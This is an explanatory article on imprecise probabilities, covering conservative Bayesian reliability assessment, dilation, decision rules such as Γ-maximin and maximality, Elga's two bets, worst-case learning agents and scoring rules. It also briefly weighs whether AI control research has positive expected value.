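| Upper probability, s = 1 | 0.0099 | Probability of failure on the next trial |
| Upper probability, s = 2 | 0.0196 | Probability of failure on the next trial |
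| 95% confidence limit | 0.0295 | The pump's failure rate |

The last row measures a different quantity from the first two, so it isn't a more cautious version of them. With s = 1, the most pessimistic prior in Walley's class produces a posterior distribution with a mean of 0.0099 and a 95th percentile of exactly 0.0295. The mean is the probability that the next trial fails, because it averages over all the failure rates the pump might have. The 95th percentile is a failure rate that the pump probably doesn't exceed.

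The confidence limit also doesn't lead directly to a probability for the next trial. Suppose the analyst adopts it as a judgement, "I am 95% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0295", and commits to nothing else. This doesn't limit the failure rate in the remaining 5% of cases, where the pump might always fail. The probability of failure on the next trial could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 0.0295 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.08, which is four times the upper probability with s = 2.

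### Worst-case claims about safety-critical software

Engineers who assess the software in a nuclear reactor's protection system face a similar problem. Their evidence from before the tests, such as the quality of the development process, rarely supports a complete prior distribution. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the parts of the prior that the evidence supports and finds the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

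In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that the software fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n tests without a failure, that the software meets a less strict requirement of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands.

The worst prior puts each share of the assessor's belief where it does the most damage. The favourable 75% goes to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000, the highest that the assessor's judgement allows, so that success in the tests supports it as little as possible. The other 25% goes to a failure rate just above one in 10,000. Software of that quality fails the requirement but passes the tests more often than anything worse would. The assessor's confidence is then at least

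0.75(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ].

This is 88% after 10,000 tests without a failure and reaches 95% after about 20,500. A 95% confidence limit of one in 10,000, which uses no prior information, would take about 30,000 tests. So even a rough prior judgement can save a lot of testing, if the assessor can justify it.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general solution to a related problem, finding the probability that the software will handle its next m demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure justify a 99% probability of handling the next 46 demands. If the assessor can defend only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above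 one in 10,000), the same conclusion requires 46,861 tests in the worst case.

The uniform prior spreads the probability in the top range over every failure rate up to 1, and a few thousand tests refute most of those rates. The worst prior puts all of that probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. Software with that failure rate has a slightly less than 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, and refuting that rate takes tens of thousands of tests. More than 40,000 of the required tests therefore depend on the shape of the uniform prior, which few assessors could defend.

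The result can be even harsher if the software fails during testing. If an assessor has given probabilities for only two ranges of failure rate, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. The worst prior puts all of the lower range's probability on perfect software, which the failure has ruled out, and all of the upper range's probability on software that fails almost every time. Salako and Muhammad deny that this is too conservative. They think it shows how little the assessor's stated beliefs rule out, and that the remedy is evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

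They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of observations. The worst prior for surviving 46 demands isn't the worst for surviving 1,000, and neither represents what the assessor believes. Robust Bayesian analysts usually report both ends of the range to show how much the answer depends on the prior, whereas users of conservative Bayesian inference report the bad end and check whether it is acceptable.

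### When successful tests reduce confidence

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign some probability to successes and failures clustering together. In their example with a requirement of one failure in 10,000 demands, tests without a failure at first raise the assessor's worst-case confidence, but after enough of them it begins to fall.

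If test outcomes are completely tied together, one success guarantees all the others, however unreliable the software is in use. This might happen because the test cases are all unusually easy, or because the testing equipment misses some failures. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would eventually fail if the tests were independent. A very long run without failure therefore begins to favour the explanation that the tests are uninformative.

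The decline doesn't happen if the assessor has some confidence that the software has no faults, since perfect software also explains an endless run of successes. But testing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the assessor starts out 70% confident that the software is perfect and gives clustering a 10% probability. The worst-case confidence then levels off at about 87.5%, however long the tests continue.

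Occasional failures can even increase confidence that a system is safe enough. Salako and Zhao consider self-driving cars, whose machine-learning software nobody expects to be perfect, and a requirement of at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. If the outcomes may not be independent, a record free of fatal events eventually undermines confidence that the cars meet this requirement. In some of their scenarios, a long record with a few fatal events lets confidence approach 100%, because those events show that the outcomes are not completely dependent on one another.

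### A prior that never learns

Suppose the engineers at the dam had refused to put any limits on the probability of a crack. Their prior interval would be 0 to 1, which is called a *vacuous* prior. A prior of 0 stays at 0 after any evidence, and a prior of 1 stays at 1, so the posterior interval is also 0 to 1. Excluding 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the class still contains arbitrarily small priors. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a prior of one in a million to only about one in 100,000, and even a likelihood ratio of a million would leave the interval unchanged.

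An upper bound alone has half of this problem, because updating can change that bound but can't raise the lower bound above 0. If the engineers say only that the probability of a crack is at most 0.20, the seepage raises the upper bound to 0.71, but the lower bound stays at 0 however much water the sensors detect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia and records several replies. Walley accepted the result, but he considered complete ignorance "a rather trivial state of uncertainty" and recommended nearly vacuous priors instead. Susanna Rinard argues that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief. A third proposal is to change the updating rule so that people discard any prior under which the evidence was extremely improbable. If the seepage had a likelihood ratio of a million, this could remove the priors that put the probability of a crack near zero.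 Someone would still have to choose the threshold for discarding a prior, and nobody has fully worked out such a rule.

Engineers can usually follow Walley's advice, since they nearly always know something about dams, but it leads to wider intervals. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) compares interval estimates for the mean of a normal distribution. Ordinary confidence intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows. Intervals from Walley's near-vacuous method are wider by a factor of about √(log n), which grows slowly as the data accumulate.

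The imprecise beta model is also close to vacuous, allowing any probability from 0 to 1 for the first trial, but its interval narrows as results come in. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that this narrowing depends on perfect observation. If any result could be misrecorded in either direction, even with a tiny probability, the interval for the next outcome stays at 0 to 1 whatever the records show.

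The pump example shows why, since its class of priors includes some that put almost all their probability on the pump always failing. A single genuine success would rule out that possibility. But suppose the log wrongly records a failure as a success once in every 1,000 trials. A pump that always fails could then produce a log of 100 successes, with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Some of the priors put so much probability on the pump always failing that even this log barely lowers it, so the upper probability of failure stays at 1.

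Piatti and colleagues conclude that their theorem casts serious doubt on such priors in real applications, where observation is rarely perfect. But the problem comes entirely from the most extreme priors in the class. If the analyst with s = 2 excludes prior means above 0.99, the upper probability after 100 recorded successes returns to about 0.019, almost what it was with a perfect log. This requires the analyst to assume, before any trials, that the pump has at least a 1% chance of starting, which is a modest assumption for most pumps.

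### Dilation

A vacuous belief about one question can also make a previously precise probability for another question vacuous. Gong and Meng discuss an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer will fight the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin, independently of the fight. A witness to both then reports only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

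Write x for the probability that the boxer wins. The probability of heads and a win for the boxer is x/2, and the probability of tails and a win for the wrestler is (1 − x)/2. Together these make 1/2, so the probability of heads, given that the events matched, is

(x/2) / (1/2) = x.

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the witness had reported that the events did *not* match, the probability of heads would be 1 − x, which has the same range. This is an example of *dilation*, in which the interval widens whichever way the evidence turns out. The seepage at the dam was not a case of dilation, because its absence would have narrowed the engineers' interval.

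The philosopher Roger White uses a similar example, with a painted coin, to argue that something has gone wrong. The witness's report seems irrelevant to the coin, so it is strange for it to change anyone's belief about heads. White also appeals to a principle called *reflection*, which requires people's present beliefs to agree with what they expect to believe later. The person knows in advance that their probability for heads will soon be the interval from 0 to 1, whatever the witness reports, so on White's view it should already be that interval.

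In reply to the first objection, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the report is irrelevant only if the boxer's chance of winning is exactly 1/2. To someone who is 90% sure that the boxer will win, the report is good evidence for heads. To someone who is 90% sure that the wrestler will win, it is equally good evidence for tails. A group of such people would all start at 1/2 for heads and end with very different probabilities, and none of them would have reasoned badly.

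The reply to the argument from reflection is that the two later states differ, even though their intervals are the same. A distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after a match gives it 0.1 after a mismatch, and these average to 1/2. Every distribution in the credal set therefore satisfies reflection, and only the interval summary appears to violate it. Wheeler likewise objects that White's reasoning is valid for point probabilities but not for lower previsions.

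These replies show that dilation is consistent, and another of Gong and Meng's examples helps explain it. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, enter a clinical trial that randomly assigns treatment I to one and treatment II to the other. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2, by symmetry. Once Oreta knows which treatment she has, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. The original 1/2 came from the random assignment and reflected no knowledge about the treatments, so learning the assignment reveals ignorance that already existed.

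Other updating rules can avoid dilation in some cases. *Dempster's rule*, from the theory of belief functions, divides the highest probability of heads and a match together by the highest probability of a match. Without the assumption that the coin and the fight are independent, these are 1/2 and 1, so heads keeps a probability of exactly 1/2. But a match has probability 1 only if the coin and the fight were certain to agree, and nothing in the story supports that. Gong and Meng conclude that each rule adds its own assumptions where information is missing, so people have to judge which ones suit the problem.

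### Whether to refuse free evidence

Dilation also threatens the principle that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers expected value. I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for someone who has point probabilities and maximises expected value. Looking first lets them choose the best option for each possible finding, instead of the single option that is best on average, and the average of these maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages.

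Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, test the principle with two urns, X and Y. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. A bet wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. Suppose first that X contains only black marbles and Y only white ones. A bettor who doesn't know which urn was chosen takes the bet, which has an expected value of $1. Someone who learns the urn first bets only if it is X, which raises the expected value to $1.50.

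Now suppose that each urn holds ten marbles and that ten of the twenty are black, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. The probability of black is still 1/2, so the bet is still worth $1. Learning which urn the coin toss selected dilates the probability of black to the interval from 0 to 1, so the bet's expected value could be anything from −$1 to $3. A bettor who always picks the option with the highest minimum expected value, a rule called *Γ-maximin*, will then refuse the bet and receive nothing. A bettor who follows this rule and foresees the refusal would pay up to $1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

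That seems irrational, since the evidence can be valuable. For example, someone who believed that X has eight black marbles and Y has two would bet on X, with an expected value of $2.20, and decline on Y, so they would expect $1.10 with the evidence and only $1 without it. Learning is not a disadvantage under any distribution in the credal set, provided that the person can act on that distribution afterwards. The loss arises because Γ-maximin evaluates the bet on each urn by its own worst case, although the two worst cases can't both be true. A bettor who could commit in advance to taking the bet on either urn would still expect exactly $1 with the evidence, and would have no reason to pay to avoid it.

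Bradley and Steele keep the generalised Bayes rule but favour a more permissive decision rule, which allows any option that no alternative clearly beats. After learning the urn, a bettor who follows this rule may take the bet or refuse it. They assume that people cannot simply bind their later choices, so the bettor has to predict what they will do after learning. They prove that such a rule never *requires* anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits it, and they argue from earlier results that no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better. This is only a partial defence for someone who thinks that paying to avoid free evidence should never be permissible.

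## Decision rules when probabilities are only bounded

The bettor who would pay to avoid learning about an urn was following Γ-maximin, one of several rules for choosing with a credal set. All the main rules reduce to maximising expected value if the set contains a single distribution, but with larger sets they often lead to different choices.

Suppose a warehouse may flood this year. A flood would cost the owner 100 (in thousands of dollars), and she can say only that its probability is between 0.01 and 0.10. She can do nothing, pay 3 for a barrier that removes the risk (full precaution), or pay 1.6 for a smaller one that halves it (half precaution). If p is the probability of a flood without a barrier, the expected costs are 100p for doing nothing, 1.6 + 50p for half precaution and 3 for full precaution.

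| Option | Expected cost if p = 0.01 | If p = 0.03 | If p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Half precaution | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Full precaution | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss if p is below 0.03, and full precaution does if p is above 0.03. Half precaution never does, because it beats doing nothing only if p is above 0.032 and beats full precaution only if p is below 0.028.

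### Rules that only exclude options

*Interval dominance* excludes an option if its lowest expected cost is higher than another option's highest. Full precaution has an expected cost of at most 3, but the expected cost could be as low as 1 for doing nothing and 2.1 for half precaution, so the rule excludes none of the three options.

This rule is crude because it can use different flood probabilities for different options. Suppose an insurer offers the owner a policy that costs 1 and pays 5 after a flood. The expected payout is at most 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, so buying the policy is worse than doing nothing at every probability in her range. But her expected cost with the policy runs from 1.95 to 10.5, and interval dominance permits buying it because 1.95 is less than 3.

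*Maximality* compares options under the same distribution. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defines it as preferring one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in your set. You may then choose any option unless you prefer another to it. This rule excludes the insurance policy, since doing nothing is always better, but permits all three original options. Half precaution is permitted because neither alternative is better across the whole interval. Doing nothing is worse if p is above 0.032, and full precaution is worse if p is below 0.028.

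*E-admissibility*, which Levi defended, permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. It therefore excludes half precaution and keeps the other two options.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility. Suppose the owner tosses a fair coin to decide between doing nothing and full precaution. Her expected cost is 1.5 + 50p, which is 0.1 less than that of half precaution at every value of p. An owner with many similar warehouses wouldn't need the coin, because she could fit full barriers to half of them. No such mixture can have a lower expected cost than an E-admissible option under every distribution. If the owner can randomise, maximality excludes half precaution too, and the two rules agree. They also agree whenever there are only two options.

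Interval dominance is still useful as a first step because it needs less computation and never excludes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep. With ten options, it requires 20 calculations, for the highest and lowest expected value of each option, while maximality may require 90 pairwise comparisons.

### Rules that select a single option

*Γ-maximin* selects the option whose worst expected value is best. The worst expected costs are 10 for doing nothing, 6.6 for half precaution and 3 for full precaution, so the owner buys the full barrier.

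The *Hurwicz criterion* takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected values. The weight on the worst is called the pessimism index, α. Doing nothing scores 10α + (1 − α), or 1 + 9α, which is lower than 3 if α is below 2/9. With a higher index, the owner should choose full precaution. Here the criterion gives the same answers as a point probability of 0.01 + 0.09α, and the owner can't use the evidence about floods to choose α.

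*Minimax regret* selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where *regret* is the difference between an option's expected cost and that of the best option for the true probability. Doing nothing has its largest regret, 7, when p is 0.10, because it costs 10 and full precaution costs 3. Full precaution has its largest regret, 2, when p is 0.01, because it costs 3 and doing nothing costs 1. The largest regret for half precaution is 3.6, when p is 0.10. The owner therefore chooses full precaution again.

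| Rule | What the owner may do |
|---|---|
| Interval dominance | Any of the three |
| Maximality | Any of the three |
| E-admissibility | Nothing or full precaution |
| Γ-maximin | Full precaution |
| Minimax regret | Full precaution |
| Hurwicz | Nothing if α is below 2/9, full precaution if it is above |

Γ-maximin and minimax regret agree here only because the upper bound is so far above 0.03. If the owner could lower it to 0.04, Γ-maximin would still choose full precaution, since doing nothing could cost 4. Minimax regret would choose doing nothing, because its largest regret would fall to 1, while full precaution could still cost her 2 more than necessary. For upper bounds between about 0.041 and 0.068, minimax regret chooses half precaution, even though half precaution is never the cheapest option.

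Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives an example where the rules disagree more widely. An investor must choose one of four stocks and knows what each would earn in three economic scenarios, but nothing about the scenarios' probabilities. The most pessimistic rule, the most optimistic rule, Hurwicz with an index of one half and minimax regret each select a different stock. Denœux calls such disagreement "disturbing" and describes attempts to choose between the rules by listing properties a good rule should have.

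One such property, which minimax regret lacks, is that adding an option nobody takes shouldn't change the choice among the others. Suppose someone offers the warehouse owner a wager that pays her 8 if there is no flood but raises her total loss to 200 if there is one. If p is 0.01, the wager's expected gain is 5.92, so the regret from full precaution rises to 8.92. The largest regret is still 7 for doing nothing, and it is 9.8 for taking the wager. Under minimax regret, the owner should therefore turn down the wager but leave the warehouse unprotected because the wager was offered.

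Γ-maximin has a different weakness. It favours whichever option has the most certain result. In the warehouse example that option is full precaution, but in other cases it may not be. If each barrier had up to a 10% chance of causing another loss of 100 itself, the worst expected costs would be 13 for full precaution and 16.6 for half precaution, and the rule would favour doing nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a similar result for policies whose effects remain uncertain within some range however much data researchers collect. A planner who picks a strategy by its worst-case result will then keep the existing policy regardless of the data, because the worst case is always one in which the new policy does harm.

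*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) concentrates on minimax regret for choosing public policies. This rule often favours spreading the risk. If the owner has many warehouses with the same unknown flood probability, fitting full barriers to seven out of every nine reduces her largest regret per warehouse from 2 to about 1.6. This hedge is sensible but doesn't remove the objection about the wager.

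### The break-even probability

The owner may not need any of these rules if she can find out whether the probability is above or below 0.03, the *break-even probability* for full precaution. In general, a precaution that costs c and prevents a loss of L is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above c/L, which here is 3/100.

If a hydrologist tells her only that the probability of a flood is at most 0.02, doing nothing is cheapest under every remaining distribution, and every rule except interval dominance excludes the alternatives. Interval dominance still permits half precaution, because 1.6 is less than the 2 that doing nothing might cost. If the hydrologist instead says the probability is at least 0.04, all the rules lead to full precaution.

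A ceiling alone can therefore show that a precaution isn't worth its cost, but not that it is, because the probability might be zero. A floor alone can show only that a precaution is worth buying. If the hydrologist says "at most 10%", maximality permits all three options, so an owner who buys the barrier is relying on a cautious rule as well as on the bound.

The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty* (2024) suggests that when a patient asks about the chance of developing a disease, a credible answer may be "20 to 40 percent" or "at least 50 percent". If aggressive treatment is better than surveillance when the chance of disease is above 30 percent, "at least 50 percent" is enough to choose treatment. "20 to 40 percent" is a narrower range, but it leaves the choice open because it includes values on both sides of 30 percent.

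Narrowing an interval is therefore useful only if it moves a bound past the break-even point. Evidence that cut the owner's range from 0.01–0.10 to 0.01–0.05 would remove more than half its width but still not determine her choice, whereas cutting it to 0.04–0.10 would remove only a third of the width and would determine her choice.

The break-even probability also depends on the size of the loss. If a flood would cost 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability for the same barrier would be 0.0003. Even an upper bound as low as 0.001 on the flood's probability would no longer show that the barrier is a waste of money.

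Loose ceilings are a particular problem for Γ-maximin. An owner who follows it will pay up to 100 times the ceiling for a barrier that removes the risk, whatever the floor is. If the hydrologist has less time and reports "at most 20%" instead of "at most 10%", the most the owner will pay doubles, with no new evidence that floods are more likely. The sum rule can produce very loose ceilings, as it did for the melamine dose. A loose ceiling is still safe to use if it falls below the break-even point, but if it falls above, it is usually better to look for a tighter bound than to apply Γ-maximin to the loose one.

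### Elga's two bets

Elga's pair of bets raises a problem for rules that permit several options. Bet A wins $15 if a claim H is false and loses $10 if it is true, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false, so taking both guarantees $5. If a person's probability for H is the interval from 10% to 80%, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all permit refusing either bet when it is offered alone, so they seem to permit refusing both when they are offered one after the other.

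Elga considers three ways to rule out refusing both bets while leaving each one optional by itself. One is that acting narrows a person's beliefs. Refusing A would narrow the interval to 60%–80%, which would make B attractive. But this makes people change their minds without evidence. Someone unsure about the weather, who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, would become confident of rain by choosing the poncho.

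Another proposal is that a person who refuses A forms a plan to accept B and must keep to it. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has already refused A, and in another nobody has offered it to her. When she considers B, her beliefs are the same in both cases, and so are the consequences of accepting or refusing it. Elga argues that rationality can't require different choices when everything she cares about is the same, and that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He makes the same objection to the third proposal, that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational.

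Elga's objection depends on the idea that only future consequences can matter to a choice. Decision theorists who defend "resolute choice" reject this because people who keep to their plans sometimes get more of what they want. Sally knows about both bets from the start, so she can compare four plans.

| Plan | Lowest expected gain | Highest expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Take both bets | $5 | $5 |
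| Take only A | −$5 | $12.50 |
| Take only B | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

Maximality applied to whole plans rules out refusing both, because taking both is better by $5 under every distribution. It permits the other three plans, so Sally can choose among them without inventing a precise probability. This fits Bradley and Steele's conclusion that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. The approach works only if she knows about the later choice in advance and sticks to her plan, which is easier for an organisation with a written budget than for someone who decides case by case.

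Γ-maximin needs no such commitment. Elga originally included it among the rules that can permit refusing both bets, but in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) he concedes that his argument does not work against it. Under this rule, Sally can reason backwards from her second choice. If she has taken A, taking B guarantees her $5, while refusing it has a worst expected value of −$5, so she will take it. If she has refused A, taking B has a worst expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it leaves her with $0, so she will refuse it. Taking A therefore leads to a certain $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she takes A and then B.

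Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that this works for any interval. The proof assumes that the person knows in advance what they will believe later, and is certain that they will remember their first choice and make the second one rationally. Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still permit refusing both bets under these conditions. Suppose Sally thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse B, whatever she does about A. If H has a probability of 80%, refusing A gives her an expected gain of $5 and taking it gives her zero, so E-admissibility permits her to refuse A. It then also permits her to refuse B, because B is a bad bet if H has a probability of 10%.

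The errata also describe a problem with betting by the midpoint of an interval. Elga had said that people who do this bet just as if they had point probabilities, but the philosopher Sarah Moss showed that this isn't always true. In the assessor's original judgements about the factory leak, the midpoints are 0.025 for severe harm, 0.2 for mild harm and 0.8 for no harm. They add up to 1.025, so someone who bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the winning ticket paying $1, would spend $1.025 and be certain to get back only $1.

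Elga's argument therefore shows that every rule for imprecise probabilities has a drawback, but not that every rule fails. Permissive rules need some way to keep a series of choices consistent, and Γ-maximin can lead people to pay to avoid useful information, as in the urn example.

### Whether maximality permits too much

When maximality permits all three options for the warehouse, it correctly reflects that the bounds don't settle the choice. The rule is harder to accept if it permits every option in almost every important decision. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defended indeterminate beliefs in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argued in 2025 that it does so for anyone who wants to do the most good impartially, counting everyone's welfare equally regardless of where or when they live.

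DiGiovanni's argument starts from *unawareness*: people haven't thought of many of the possibilities that would matter to their choice. Even the possibilities they have thought of, such as "misaligned AI takes over", cover a huge variety of futures. They can't assume that the possibilities they have missed resemble the ones they know, because they tend to notice ideas that interest them or that circulate among their friends. He concludes that the expected value of any strategy should be a very wide range. He then applies maximality, under which neither of two strategies is better overall if each is better than the other under some reasonable distributions. The same rule applies when a strategy is compared with doing nothing.

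He illustrates this with research on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems even if they are misaligned. Suppose the research reduces the probability of a permanent AI takeover by 2 percentage points. One of those points goes to a future under benevolent humans, 0.1 to a future under malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that a future run by AI would be worthless, and in this calculation he gives it a value of 0.7, against −0.2 for malevolent humans and 0 for everything else. If the benevolent future is worth 2.0, the research has a net value of

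−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0058.

If it is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. He thinks both values are reasonable and that the research might increase the risk of a takeover, for example by making AI companies complacent. So he sees no impartial reason to prefer doing the research to not doing it. People may still have other reasons, such as obligations to those around them.

A later reply on the Effective Altruism Forum blames the decision rule. Suppose someone puts the probability that a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe between 0.45 and 0.65. Maximality permits them to support a pause, oppose it or do neither, since supporting it is better at 0.65 and worse at 0.45. The reply objects that only the two ends of the interval matter, although most of it favours a pause, and that the person has the same options as someone whose probability is exactly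 0.5. In an earlier discussion, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant similarly argued that a forecaster who says "10% to 40%" should either combine the analysis into one figure or explain when each end applies. Another answered that this argument criticised imprecise beliefs themselves, not maximality.

Giving a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 that a pause reduces the risk is not quite the same as giving even odds. Suppose supporting a pause is worth 1 if the pause reduces the risk and −1 if it increases it, and neither supporting nor opposing it is worth 0. Someone whose probability is exactly 0.5 is indifferent, so a side benefit of 0.05 to either option would decide the matter. For the interval from 0.45 to 0.65, the expected value of support runs from −0.1 to 0.3. A side benefit of more than 0.1 would make support better across the whole interval,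 while staying neutral would need one of more than 0.3. The lean towards a pause therefore affects the person's choices once there are other considerations.

The objection is stronger for very lopsided intervals. Without side benefits, maximality gives the same result for an interval from 0.499 to 0.99 as for one from 0.01 to 0.501. One possible remedy is to measure how much of the credal set favours each option. In the warehouse example, full precaution is cheapest across seven-ninths of the interval. But treating that share as a reason to buy the barrier means treating every probability in the interval as equally likely. That assumption is a second-order distribution, which leads back to a point probability.

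Γ-maximin would give an answer in DiGiovanni's case, but the answer would depend on the worst future anyone considered for each option, and unawareness makes those worst cases especially arbitrary. A forum post that links to Elga's paper instead rejects imprecise beliefs altogether, saying that probabilities should be sharp and so the unawareness argument is no cause for concern. Elga's later concession weakens that response, but the argument about two bets still counts against maximality, the rule DiGiovanni relies on.

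The main disagreement is about how wide the range of reasonable probabilities should be. Maximality permits everything in DiGiovanni's example because the set includes distributions under which the research backfires badly enough to outweigh its benefits. If a narrower set could be defended, maximality might favour the research. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubt that any plausible imprecision would undermine the case for improving the long-term future.

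### Experiments with worst-case learners

Researchers have begun to build worst-case rules into machine-learning agents, so the rules' benefits and drawbacks can be measured. One approach is *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory from AI safety research for agents whose models can't include the real world in full detail. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. Unlike an ordinary Γ-maximin agent, it still counts what its policy would have earned if the evidence had come out differently, which is meant to keep its later choices in line with its original plan. In the urn problem, such an agent could accept the bet whichever urn the coin selected, and it would have no reason to avoid finding out which urn it was.

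Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. An agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The ordinary Bayesian agents began with a probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent used no such probability.

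| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected reward the agent lost compared with the best policy for its world. The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lost it a lot of reward. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals choosing it 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

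In another test, the first arm's chance of paying could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second's anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have kept choosing it even if the first had paid better for a long time. That persistence makes sense against an opponent who might be setting a trap, but it would forgo winnings on an ordinary slot machine. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single corner of the range.

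*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combined Γ-maximin with a measure based only on the worst losses, such as the average of the worst 5%. In a simulated driving task, a short route across three hazardous squares had a higher expected reward than a longer, safe route, but about 27% of drives along it ended in a crash. The agents had to plan from recorded data that sometimes included very few observations of the hazards.

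An agent that maximised expected reward always took the short route. A second agent tried to avoid the worst losses but relied on a point estimate of the crash probability. If the data contained no crashes, it estimated the probability as zero and drove straight through the hazards. A third agent also tried to avoid the worst losses but used a credal set. It never crashed, because after a few safe crossings its set still included a substantial chance of a crash. Once there were enough data to estimate the danger accurately, both risk-averse agents took the long route, so the credal set made a difference only while data were scarce. The credal agent gave up some expected reward, since the short route was better on average.

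The same researchers tested their method on medical images of tissue, which they corrupted to imitate poor conditions. Its worst losses were no higher than those of the other risk-averse methods at any level of corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on the cleaner images but lower on the most corrupted ones, where caution improved the average result as well as the worst ones.

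## Scoring interval forecasts and how people read them

In experiments with learning agents, researchers judge imprecise beliefs by the choices they lead to. Human forecasters often publish only probabilities, so rewarding accuracy requires comparing the forecast itself with what happened. A *scoring rule* does this by assigning a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome.

The best-known rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports r expects a penalty of

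q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q. Any other report raises the expected penalty, so forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. A score with this property is called *strictly proper*. Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

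De Finetti came to prefer scores to betting prices because a bet has an opponent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance but expects the opponent to put it at 75%. By announcing a price of 70%, that person can sell the opponent bets for more than they think the bets are worth, while hiding their real opinion. Separate buying and selling prices don't solve this problem. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that the only safe prices against an opponent who already knows the outcome are 0 for buying and 1 for selling, which reveal nothing about the person's opinion.

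### Why intervals are hard to score

Suppose an engineer says that a dam has at most a 5% chance of failing this year, and it fails. The engineer may still have been right, since events with a 5% chance do happen. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast gave that outcome no chance of happening. The interval from 0 to 1 includes every possible probability, so no record of outcomes can count against it.

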